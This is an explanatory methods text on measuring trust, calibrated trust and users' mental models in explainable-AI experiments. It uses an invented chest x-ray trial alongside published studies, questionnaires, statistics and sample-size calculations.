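People's actions don't always reveal how much they trust an AI. Suppose one doctor in the invented trial thinks the AI is unreliable, but she has 40 x-rays to read in an hour and accepts its outputs to save time. Another doctor thinks it is excellent, but diagnoses every x-ray herself before looking at the output, because she is responsible for the patient. The first doctor relies on the AI more than the second does, but trusts it less.

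Several other concepts are easy to confuse with trust:

| Concept | Meaning for a doctor in the trial | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | She expects the AI to help her diagnose correctly | Questionnaire |
| Reliance | She acts on its output | Her decisions |
| Satisfaction | She feels that she understands the AI well enough | Questionnaire |
| Confidence in her own answer | She thinks her diagnosis is right | A rating for each x-ray |
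| Trustworthiness | The AI deserves her trust, for example because it is accurate | Tests of the AI |

Satisfaction, trust and confidence can move in opposite directions. If a heat map shows that the AI relied on the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray film, a doctor may be completely satisfied with the explanation and lose her trust in the AI, both because she now understands what it is doing. Her confidence in her own diagnosis can also rise without trust in the AI if the AI happens to agree with her.

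Researchers also need to specify what people are supposed to trust, because a doctor might reasonably trust an accurate classifier but distrust the heat maps that explain its predictions. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies from 2015 to 2019. Fifteen measured trust in the model, but only three of the 17 that included explanations measured trust in the explanation.

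### The main questionnaires

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) offers one scale for trust and another for satisfaction with explanations. Most of the trust scale comes from existing questionnaires about automation. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, comes from research on robots.

| Scale | Items | Sample content, paraphrased |
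|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's trust scale | 8, rated 1 to 5 | The tool works well; its outputs are predictable; I am wary of it; it does better than a novice would |
| Hoffman's satisfaction scale | 7, rated 1 to 5 | The explanation tells me how the tool works; it has enough detail; it shows me how accurate the tool is |
| MDMT, 2019 version | 16, rated 0 to 7 | How reliable, skilled, principled or sincere is it? |

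Hoffman and colleagues describe their trust scale as a measure of trust in explanations, but its items are about the tool. One item is about speed, and a doctor could rate a tool as fast even if she considers it useless. Another is about whether she can count on the tool to always be correct. If the AI is right on 80% of x-rays, she should disagree, so a higher score on this item is not better.

The MDMT treats trust as a set of beliefs about an agent's qualities. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they built it. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people whether each was closer to trust in an agent's capacity or to personal trust. The ratings suggested four dimensions: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups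 of their own choosing, and the results supported a fifth dimension, benevolence. The current version has 20 items.

People may not use all these distinctions when they rate a particular agent. Scores on different dimensions often correlate above 0.5, and analyses typically find only two factors, performance and morality. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), an experiment with 798 people, also supported two factors. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that the measure may not work reliably when people interact with a robot, because people in the validation studies rated written descriptions of robots.

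The performance items would probably be enough for the invented trial, since it makes little sense to ask whether a program that outputs "pneumonia" is sincere. The MDMT also lets people answer "Does Not Fit", which Ullman and Malle (2019) treat as a missing value in the scale's instructions. This option avoids meaningless ratings but can bias a comparison. If written explanations made an AI seem more like a person, more doctors in the XAI condition would rate its sincerity, and the two groups' average sincerity ratings would come from different kinds of doctors. Researchers should report how often each group chose "Does Not Fit".

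### Trust and distrust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire that researchers now use most often to measure trust in AI. It was designed for automation in general. Seven of its 12 items express trust and five express distrust. Its developers treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust items before averaging all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2025, tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two staged videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems performed well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. These were the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

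| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

The questionnaire clearly separates good systems from terrible ones, but this doesn't show that it could separate an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with a single factor, but it didn't meet one of the researchers' own criteria for a good fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original study from 2000. Even −0.70 overstates how closely the two are related, because it partly reflects the large difference between the good and bad systems. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched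 the same video.

People with very different levels of trust and distrust can therefore get the same combined score. A doctor who has barely used the AI might score 2 for trust and 2 for distrust. Another, who has seen it do very well on some x-rays and badly on others, might score 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. Once the distrust ratings are reversed, both doctors get a combined score of 3.7.

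Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may have another cause. Some people misread or overlook negative wording, which can make negative items form a separate factor even if they measure the same attitude as the positive ones. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, but reporting both scores still makes sense because participants answer the same 12 items either way.

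*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found that a short form of an established scale predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI much as the full scale did. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire specifically for health advice, with a four-item version. A short, validated scale is better than a question the researchers made up, because its results are easier to compare with those of other studies.

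### Calibrated trust

Trust ratings like those the dermatologists gave in the melanoma experiment can show that explanations raised trust, but not whether the increase was warranted. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Researchers have to vary how trustworthy the system is to test for this.

Suppose researchers repeat the invented trial with two AIs, one right on 80% of the x-rays and the other on 60%. They randomly assign doctors to one of the AIs, with or without heat maps, and ask for a trust rating from 1 to 5:

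| | AI condition | XAI condition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80% | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| AI right on 60% | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The heat maps raised trust in both AIs equally. Doctors still rate the better AI only 0.4 points higher, so the heat maps haven't helped them tell a good system from a poor one. The relevant quantity is the change in this gap:

(3.9 − 3.5) − (3.4 − 3.0) = 0

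If trust in the weaker AI had fallen to 2.6 instead, the gap would have grown by 0.9 points, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

An equal rise in trust might still be an improvement if doctors had trusted both AIs too little. Researchers can't tell from the ratings, because a rating of 3.9 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. They can also ask doctors how many x-rays out of 100 they expect each AI to diagnose correctly. Suppose the better AI gets 80 right and the weaker one 60. Without heat maps, doctors expect 75 and 65, so both estimates are off by 5. With heat maps, they expect 85 and 75, so the estimates are off by 5 and 15, and trust has become less calibrated.

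With this design, detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. For an effect of half a standard deviation, that means about 500 doctors instead of 126. The weaker AI should be a real model, perhaps one trained on fewer images, that reads the same x-rays and produces its own heat maps. If researchers instead changed some of the better AI's outputs, the heat maps would no longer explain those outputs.

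Hoffman and colleagues criticise the idea of calibration for treating trust as a single state that settles at an ideal value. They argue that people normally trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others. A doctor may be right to trust the AI on clear x-rays and distrust it on blurred ones, but a single overall rating would not show the difference. Researchers could ask about each kind of x-ray separately and compare the answers with the AI's accuracy on each.

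### Predicting the AI's answer and making a decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether researchers can use trust ratings or a simple proxy task to find out which explanation leads to better decisions. The proxy task, which stood in for the task people would really do, was to predict the AI's answer.

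In both experiments, people on Mechanical Turk saw 24 pictures of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up at least a certain share of the meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation from the AI, each for 12 questions, in random order. One showed four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

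In the prediction task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a single statement about trusting the AI to assess fat content.

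| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the prediction task trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (p = 0.02), while people in the decision task trusted it more when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). But when the AI was wrong, people made significantly better decisions with the similar meals (p = 0.01), even though they trusted that version less. The pictures may have made some mistakes obvious, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Scores on the prediction task did not indicate that one explanation would lead to better decisions.

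Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task changed people's preferences by forcing them to study the explanations, which people making decisions could ignore. They also had 11 people think aloud while doing the decision task. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. Thinking aloud may have the same effect as predicting the AI's answer, although the group was small and mostly graduate students.

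The experiments show that people can give higher trust ratings to the wrong explanation, but not that they always do. Adding explanations to the recommendation raised both trust (from 3.17 to 3.56) and accuracy (from 68% to 74%). The evidence for the accuracy gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Buçinca and colleagues also compared only averages, so they didn't test whether the people who trusted the AI most made the worst decisions.

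With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the similar meals were better overall than the list of ingredients by 0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 3 = 1.5 points, a difference that was not significant. If the figures in the table held for a more accurate AI, the list of ingredients would be better once the AI was right more than 83% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

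### Why measure trust at all?

Participants in an experiment have to look at the AI's output, but doctors at work can often ignore it. Suppose the accuracies in the invented trial (70% unaided, 78% with the AI and 80% with heat maps) hold at work, but only half the doctors use the plain tool. The hospital's average accuracy would be 74%. If adding heat maps raised the share of doctors using the tool to three-quarters, the average would be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 = 77.5%. Heat maps would then add 3.5 percentage points at the hospital, compared with 2 in the experiment.

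Some evidence suggests that trust affects adoption. McGrath and colleagues found that trust predicts intentions to rely on an AI, though people may not act on those intentions. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), trust had a correlation of 0.44 with how often people used generative AI. This could mean that trust leads to use, that use builds trust, or both. Researchers could test whether explanations increase adoption by letting doctors switch the tool on or off after the main test and counting how many keep using it.

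Adoption is only good if the tool helps. If heat maps persuade doctors to use an AI that makes them less accurate, the increase in trust does harm. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend using trust ratings alongside measures of performance.

### What happened to clinicians' trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Five reported that explanations increased trust, and two found that they could increase or decrease it. The review's abstract lists the remaining three as showing no effect, but its discussion lists one of those three as inconclusive.

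A count like this gives every study the same weight, although one had two participants and another had 295. The studies also measured different things. Cabitza and colleagues treated radiologists' confidence in their own classifications as a sign of trust. Liu, Chen and colleagues surveyed the 295 physicians and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of doctors with and without explanations. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues reported that explanations increased trust, but did not make clear how they measured it or how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in every study.

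None of the ten studies assessed how much trust would have been appropriate, and some of the increases in trust may have been harmful. In an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues with 41 medical practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't learn from the review whether explanations make trust more appropriate, even where they clearly increase it.

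### When and how to ask

The timing of a rating can change the result. Hoffman and colleagues note that trust can collapse quickly after a conspicuous error and be hard to restore. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task, the AI made mistakes on questions 22 and 23, just before the final trust rating. Half the participants saw each explanation last, so this couldn't favour either one, but the ratings might have been higher if the mistakes had come earlier. Asking people to rate their trust several times shows how it develops. Malle and Ullman suggest a ten-item version of their questionnaire for this, so that people don't start answering mindlessly.

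It is better to have doctors rate the AI before they learn their total score, because those who did well may give it some of the credit. The XAI group might then report more trust because it scored higher, even if the heat maps themselves didn't affect trust. But doctors who never learn any correct answers have little basis for judging how accurate the AI is, so researchers testing calibrated trust should tell them the answer after each x-ray, in every condition.

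Some questions are also leading. In one study in the clinicians' review, Evans and colleagues reported that 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. People asked this question may feel encouraged to say that the explanations worked, and they have to guess how much they would have trusted the AI without them. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the AI and XAI groups the same neutral question about the tool and comparing their answers.

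The unaided group can't say how much it trusts the AI because it has never seen the tool. Buçinca and colleagues rightly left this group out of the questions about the AI. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of explanations on trust but not the effect of assistance, and they should not give unaided doctors a trust score of zero or the scale's midpoint.

Unaided doctors can still rate their trust in AI generally. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, includes 11 items about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools". Asking all three groups such questions before and after the invented trial could show whether using the tool changes doctors' general attitude to AI, but it would not show how much the unaided doctors would trust this particular tool.

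## Measuring causal and mental models

Researchers also use the evaluation phase to find out how the doctor believes the AI works, because how far she should trust it depends on how it actually works. They can also ask about the other two subjects on Franklin's list, the task and the wider domain. In the invented trial, the task is to classify these particular x-rays and the domain is lung disease.

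An explanation can be true of the AI but misleading about disease. Suppose the AI has learned to use one hospital's metal letter, which coincided with pneumonia in the training images. For one patient, a counterfactual explanation reads, "Without this letter, the output would be 'no pneumonia'." A doctor might draw three conclusions:

| Subject | Conclusion | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The letter makes the AI more likely to output "pneumonia" | Yes |
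| The world | Something about this hospital gives people pneumonia | Not on this evidence, since it may simply treat sicker patients |
| The task | The letter is a good clue to the right answer | Only if it also coincides with pneumonia in the test x-rays |

A question such as "How important is the letter?" could be about any of these, so researchers need to ask about each one separately.

### Mistaking the AI's logic for causes in the world

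In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether laypeople make this kind of mistake. They asked 93 people how a friend called Tom could raise his salary. Participants considered nine factors, including having an advanced degree, renting a penthouse and owning an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

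For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The two ratings can differ a lot. For example, renting a penthouse suggests that someone has a high salary but is unlikely to raise it.

The AI's prediction alone raised people's expectations (p = 0.03) but not their recommendations (p = 0.74). Adding counterfactual explanations raised recommendations (p < 0.001) but not expectations (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a high salary, but not about what correlates with one.

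In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn tried to correct this. Half the participants read a note saying that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. For the explanation group, the note added that the AI's explanations were also about correlations. The note lowered that group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. But in this experiment the prediction alone also raised recommendations, so those of people who saw explanations and the note were still higher than those of people who had heard nothing about AI.

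The p-values are probably too small. The effect size Tešić and Hahn report for the first experiment is consistent with treating all 837 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. The recommendations are also an indirect measure of causal beliefs. Participants read that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had an office plant, and were then asked whether he should buy one. Some may have taken the explanation as a hint to recommend the plant, and the note as a hint not to. A more direct question would be how much Tom's salary would change if he bought the plant.

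### Ways to find out what people believe

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reviews methods from psychology for measuring mental models and recommends using more than one, because a person can do well on one and badly on another.

One method is to have people predict the AI's output, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls forward simulation. The researchers show a doctor a new x-ray, with or without an explanation, and hide the output until she has predicted it. *CoAX* treats the ability to predict the output as a prerequisite for effective teamwork. But a doctor can score well without knowing anything about the AI. In the invented trial, unaided doctors' diagnoses match the AI's output on 70% of the x-rays, so a doctor who assumes the AI will always agree with her predicts 70% of its outputs correctly. The most informative test cases are those where the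 AI's logic leads to the wrong diagnosis, such as an x-ray that shows clear lungs and the metal letter.

What-if questions test this more directly. The doctor sees an x-ray and the AI's output, and predicts what the output would be if, for example, someone erased the letter. The researchers then run the altered image through the AI. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-step version, in which the predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it. Human predictors may improve partly because they get a second try, so a control group should answer twice without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that explanations can add little when the first predictions are already accurate.

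What-if questions can also expose conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original prediction. A counterfactual shows only the smallest change that would produce a different output. If the AI outputs "pneumonia" mainly because of a large patch of haze, erasing the letter might still be enough to change the output. What-if questions are limited to the changes that the researchers thought of.

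Franklin suggests two methods that use diagrams. In one, the nearest-neighbour task, participants choose the diagram closest to their beliefs. The options might show the AI using the haze, the letter, both, or the shape of the heart. The task is quick, but people can guess, a diagram may give them an idea they didn't have, and their belief may not be among the options.

The other method is concept mapping, in which participants draw the diagram themselves. They write down the relevant concepts, or get them on cards, and connect them with lines labelled, for example, "is part of" or "causes". A causal graph is a stricter version with only arrows from causes to effects. Drawing reveals beliefs that the researchers didn't anticipate, but it takes longer, and a plain arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is or whether it depends on something else. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study in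 which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions.

Participants can also explain the AI aloud, while they work or afterwards. Researchers record the explanation, break it into claims and compare these with an expert's. The explanations provide rich information but are slow to analyse, and the method favours people who are good with words. Explaining something can also improve a person's understanding of it, so this task should come after the other tests or go to a random half of the participants.

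Finally, researchers can ask participants who is to blame for an error, since Franklin expects mental models to affect whether people blame the AI. Suppose the AI outputs "pneumonia" for a healthy patient because of the letter, and the doctor agrees. Participants could divide 100 points of blame among the doctor, the AI and its developers. Someone who knows about the letter might give more to the developers, who chose the training images. But people who agree about what caused the error may still disagree about whether the doctor had a duty to catch it, so researchers would do better to ask first what caused the error and what would have prevented it.

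### Scoring a drawing

To score a causal graph, researchers compare it with a reference graph. Suppose the reference in the invented trial shows causes in the world and has six arrows, and that one doctor draws five:

| Arrow | In the reference | In her drawing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia → fever | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Heart failure → haze | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Hospital → metal letter | Yes | Yes | Correct |
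| Pneumonia → haze | Yes | Drawn as haze → pneumonia | Reversed |
| Smoking → pneumonia | Yes | No | Missing |
| Pneumonia → cough | Yes | No | Missing |
| Metal letter → pneumonia | No | Yes | Extra |

Precision is the share of her arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference arrows that she drew correctly:

precision = 3 / 5 = 60%

recall = 3 / 6 = 50%

Recall and precision are both necessary, because a doctor who drew all 56 possible arrows between these eight concepts would have 100% recall but only 11% precision. Hoffman and colleagues suggest calculating the percentage of an expert's claims that the user also makes. This measures recall, so it doesn't penalise false beliefs.

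The reversed arrow counts as an error in both scores. If the researchers cared only about which concepts she connects, the arrow would count as correct, raising her precision to 80% and her recall to 67%. They should choose the rule before seeing the drawings and report reversed arrows separately, because reversing cause and effect is a different mistake from overlooking a connection.

Her scores also depend on what the reference describes. Suppose the AI uses only the haze and the metal letter. If "pneumonia" in her drawing means the AI's output, the correct arrows are haze → pneumonia and metal letter → pneumonia, the two that were wrong before. Her recall is now 100%, and her precision is 40% because her other three arrows have nothing to do with the AI. The same drawing can include everything the AI uses and still reverse cause and effect in the disease. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers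 can provide separate cards for "the patient has pneumonia" and "the AI outputs 'pneumonia'".

Neither reference is easy to obtain, because experts can disagree about causes in the world and perhaps nobody knows exactly how a complex model works. Researchers can at least check individual arrows in the AI's graph by masking part of the image, as in a fidelity test.

### Feeling that one understands

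People may not know how well they understand the AI, so asking them may be unreliable, though it would be much easier than testing them. One reason is that people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in 40 people supervised by a researcher over video and 107 who took part online alone. Participants studied an AI that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also load more requests or invent their own.

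After exploring the explanations, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI worked. They then answered eight questions about its predictions and finally saw their score. The online group had also begun by studying predictions without explanations. At every stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Average self-rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | | 4.33 |
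| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the understanding they gain from explanations.

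The supervised group's results fit this account well, since writing an explanation significantly lowered their ratings. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings fell significantly only when they saw their score. Anyone who learns that they got a third of the answers right is likely to lower their rating, so this drop shows that the online group had expected to do better, but not that the explanations had misled them. They had already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and explanations added only 0.42. A group that took the same test without explanations would have shown how much the explanations increased real understanding and how much they increased overconfidence.

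### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Baer and colleagues measured understanding with a test and varied how accurate the explanations were. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI assigned a curve to class A if one short stretch of it was a peak and to class B if that stretch was a valley. Other parts of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heat map to find the right stretch. In some groups, the researchers shifted the map so that it covered only part of that stretch.

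After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap between heat map and decisive stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Scores were significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Even with perfect maps, many people scored close to chance while others did very well, so few scored near the average of 69%. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of scores as well as the mean.

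Some participants predicted the AI's classifications accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it used. They may have followed a different rule that happened to work on these curves, or they may have understood the real rule but been unable to put it into words. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with what-if questions, such as how the AI would classify a curve if its decisive peak became a valley and the rest stayed the same.

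The heat map stayed on the screen during the test, so the experiment measured how well people could use an explanation, rather than how well they could predict the AI without one. Every group saw heat maps, so the results show that bad maps are worse than good ones but not exactly how much good ones help.

### Do better mental models improve trust and performance?

Hoffman and colleagues propose that good explanations give users a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They present this as a hypothesis. Each link needs its own evidence:

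| Link | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Explanation → mental model | Randomly assign explanations, then test understanding |
| Mental model → appropriate trust | Randomly assign a lesson about how the AI works, then compare trust in a good AI and a poor one |
| Mental model → performance | Randomly assign the same lesson, then compare accuracy |

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned the quality of the heat maps, so their experiment supports the link from explanations to mental models, at least for people's ability to predict the AI. The other links are harder to test, and researchers often rely on correlations instead.

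Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. A common way to estimate it is

mediated effect = effect of the explanation on understanding × change in accuracy per point of understanding

Suppose that in the invented trial, doctors with heat maps score 10 points higher on what-if questions than doctors in the AI condition, and that among doctors in the same condition, each extra point goes with 0.2 points of diagnostic accuracy. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 10 × 0.2 = 2 points of accuracy, which is the whole explanation effect. This result does not establish that heat maps help doctors only by teaching them how the AI works.

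The 10-point gain in understanding can be attributed to the heat map because doctors were randomly assigned to get one. Their level of understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so the 0.2-point rise in accuracy with each point of understanding may not be causal. Careful doctors, for example, may both study the AI more closely and read x-rays better. If carefulness accounts for three-quarters of the correlation, each point of understanding raises accuracy by only 0.05 points, and the mediated effect is half a point. The other 1.5 points must then have another source, such as doctors using the map to find haze they had overlooked. Adjusting for baseline accuracy would remove some of this error, but not the part due to unmeasured traits.

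Another problem is that if researchers measure understanding only in the evaluation phase, they measure it after the diagnoses it is supposed to have improved. By then, doctors who trusted the AI may have spent longer on its explanations and so understood it better, in which case trust improved the mental model. Researchers could test understanding after the practice x-rays instead. But asking people to predict the AI's output may itself make them study the explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected, so only a random half of each group should take the early test. Self-ratings are also a problem, because people who tend to give high ratings will report both more trust and more understanding.

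*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations can change people's decisions without measurably changing how well they predict the AI. Its 236 participants, divided into four groups, estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw feature importance, ordinary counterfactuals or "interval" counterfactuals, which give a range of values (such as a floor area of 110 to 130 square metres) instead of a single value.

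When the AI's prediction was on the screen, people who saw interval counterfactuals estimated house prices more accurately than people without explanations (p < 0.05). Everyone then had to estimate both the price and the AI's prediction without help, and the groups did not differ significantly on either. Later, when people could choose between the AI's estimate and their own, the interval counterfactual group chose the AI's more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), but only when they had complete information about the house.

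Röber and colleagues count more accurate price estimates as better understanding of the model, but people could have improved their estimates just by moving them closer to the AI's prediction. Asking people to predict the AI's output is a better test of understanding, and it showed no clear benefit. This doesn't rule out mediation, because a simple comparison with about 59 people per group has 80% power only for an SMD of about 0.5 or more.

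Good performance is also weak evidence of a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. They still suggest testing the mental models of 10 to 12 representative participants and, if the results correlate with performance, using performance as a substitute in later studies. That sample is too small, because with 12 participants an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87.

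A stronger test would change doctors' understanding without using heat maps. Researchers could give half the doctors in the AI condition a short lesson about the metal letter, and the other half an equally long lesson about something irrelevant. If the lesson about the letter raised what-if scores by 10 points and accuracy by half a point, this would suggest that understanding accounts for about a quarter of the heat map's benefit. This assumes that the lesson affects accuracy only by improving doctors' understanding of the AI, and that understanding gained from a lesson is as useful as understanding gained from heat maps. To test appropriate trust, researchers could repeat the lesson with a second AI that ignores the letter, telling doctors which AI they are using. The lesson should then lower trust only in the AI that uses the letter.

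With the usual standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a half-point gain in accuracy would take about 6,280 doctors per group. A more realistic first step is to test whether better understanding improves decisions at all, using a task for laypeople in which knowing the AI's flaw makes a large difference.

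## Individual differences

The explanation effect is an average, and averages can hide large differences between people. Suppose half the doctors in the invented trial are experienced at reading x-rays and half are novices:

| | AI condition | XAI condition | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 74% | 77% | +3 points |
| Experts | 82% | 83% | +1 point |
| All doctors | 78% | 80% | +2 points |

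Experts do better in both conditions, so expertise predicts accuracy here. The explanation effect also differs between the two kinds of doctor by 3 − 1 = 2 points, a difference statisticians call an interaction. This is evidence that expertise is also a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of the explanation effect. If both kinds of doctor had gained 2 points, expertise would still predict accuracy but wouldn't be a moderator.

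### Five characteristics

| Characteristic | What it means for a doctor in the trial | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Task expertise | She is good at diagnosing pneumonia from x-rays | Unaided test |
| Knowledge of AI | She knows how such systems learn and go wrong | Test with right and wrong answers |
| Cognitive style | She takes in words more easily than pictures, or the reverse | Questionnaire |
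| Willingness to think hard, or "need for cognition" | She enjoys working through difficult problems | Questionnaire |
| General tendency to trust machines | She expects technology to work, before seeing this tool | Questionnaire about technology in general |

In an experiment with a baseline phase, participants' performance in that phase already measures their expertise at the task. Job titles and years of practice are cruder measures, because some people with long experience are still bad at the task.

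A test measures knowledge of AI better than a self-rating does. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) used both with 149 people and found a correlation of only 0.29 between them. The correlation might have been higher if the study hadn't excluded everyone who got less than half the test right. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with human-resources managers, those who rated their own AI literacy highly understood the system less well than the others.

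### Before or after the test?

Franklin puts individual differences in the evaluation phase, at the end. That works for facts that using the tool can't change, such as a doctor's age or years of practice, but the tool may have changed attitudes and self-rated skill by then. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked people before and after their experiment what they expected of AI. Expectations rose significantly among online workers who had seen written explanations (p = 0.03).

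Even scores on a test of AI knowledge may be affected by the experiment if people take the test at the end. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), an experiment on self-driving cars, the median AI-literacy score was 68 among people who could ask questions about the explanations and 64 in the baseline group. The differences between the four conditions were of borderline significance (p = 0.052), but explanations of an AI could plausibly teach people about AI.

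Measuring trust after doctors have seen the AI's explanations can make trust look like a moderator when it isn't. Suppose the AI and XAI groups each have 50 doctors. In each group, the 25 who trust machines average 84% accuracy and the 25 who are wary average 72%. The heat map changes nobody's accuracy, but it leads five wary doctors in the XAI group to describe themselves as trusting. That group then has 30 "trusting" doctors, who average 82%. Researchers who compared them with the trusting doctors in the AI group would wrongly conclude that heat maps make trusting people 2 points less accurate.

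It is therefore best to measure attitudes and self-ratings before people see the tool. Questions about trusting machines might make doctors wary if asked just before the first x-ray, so a separate survey some days earlier would be better still. Khadar and colleagues asked their questions about personality and AI knowledge in a separate intake survey.

### How many people it takes to find a moderator

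Moderators are much harder to detect than average effects, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If an experiment splits N people evenly between two conditions and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. Estimating an interaction requires comparing four groups of N/4, such as novices and experts with and without heat maps, which doubles the standard error to 4σ/√N.

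An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times as many people. One half as large needs sixteen times as many, because it is half the size and has twice the standard error. With a standard deviation of 10 points among both novices and experts, 780 doctors are enough to detect an average effect of 2 points with 80% power. The number needed to detect the interaction depends on how unequally the two kinds of doctor benefit:

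| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Interaction | Doctors needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 points | 4 points | 780 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3,140 |
| 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1 point | 12,540 |

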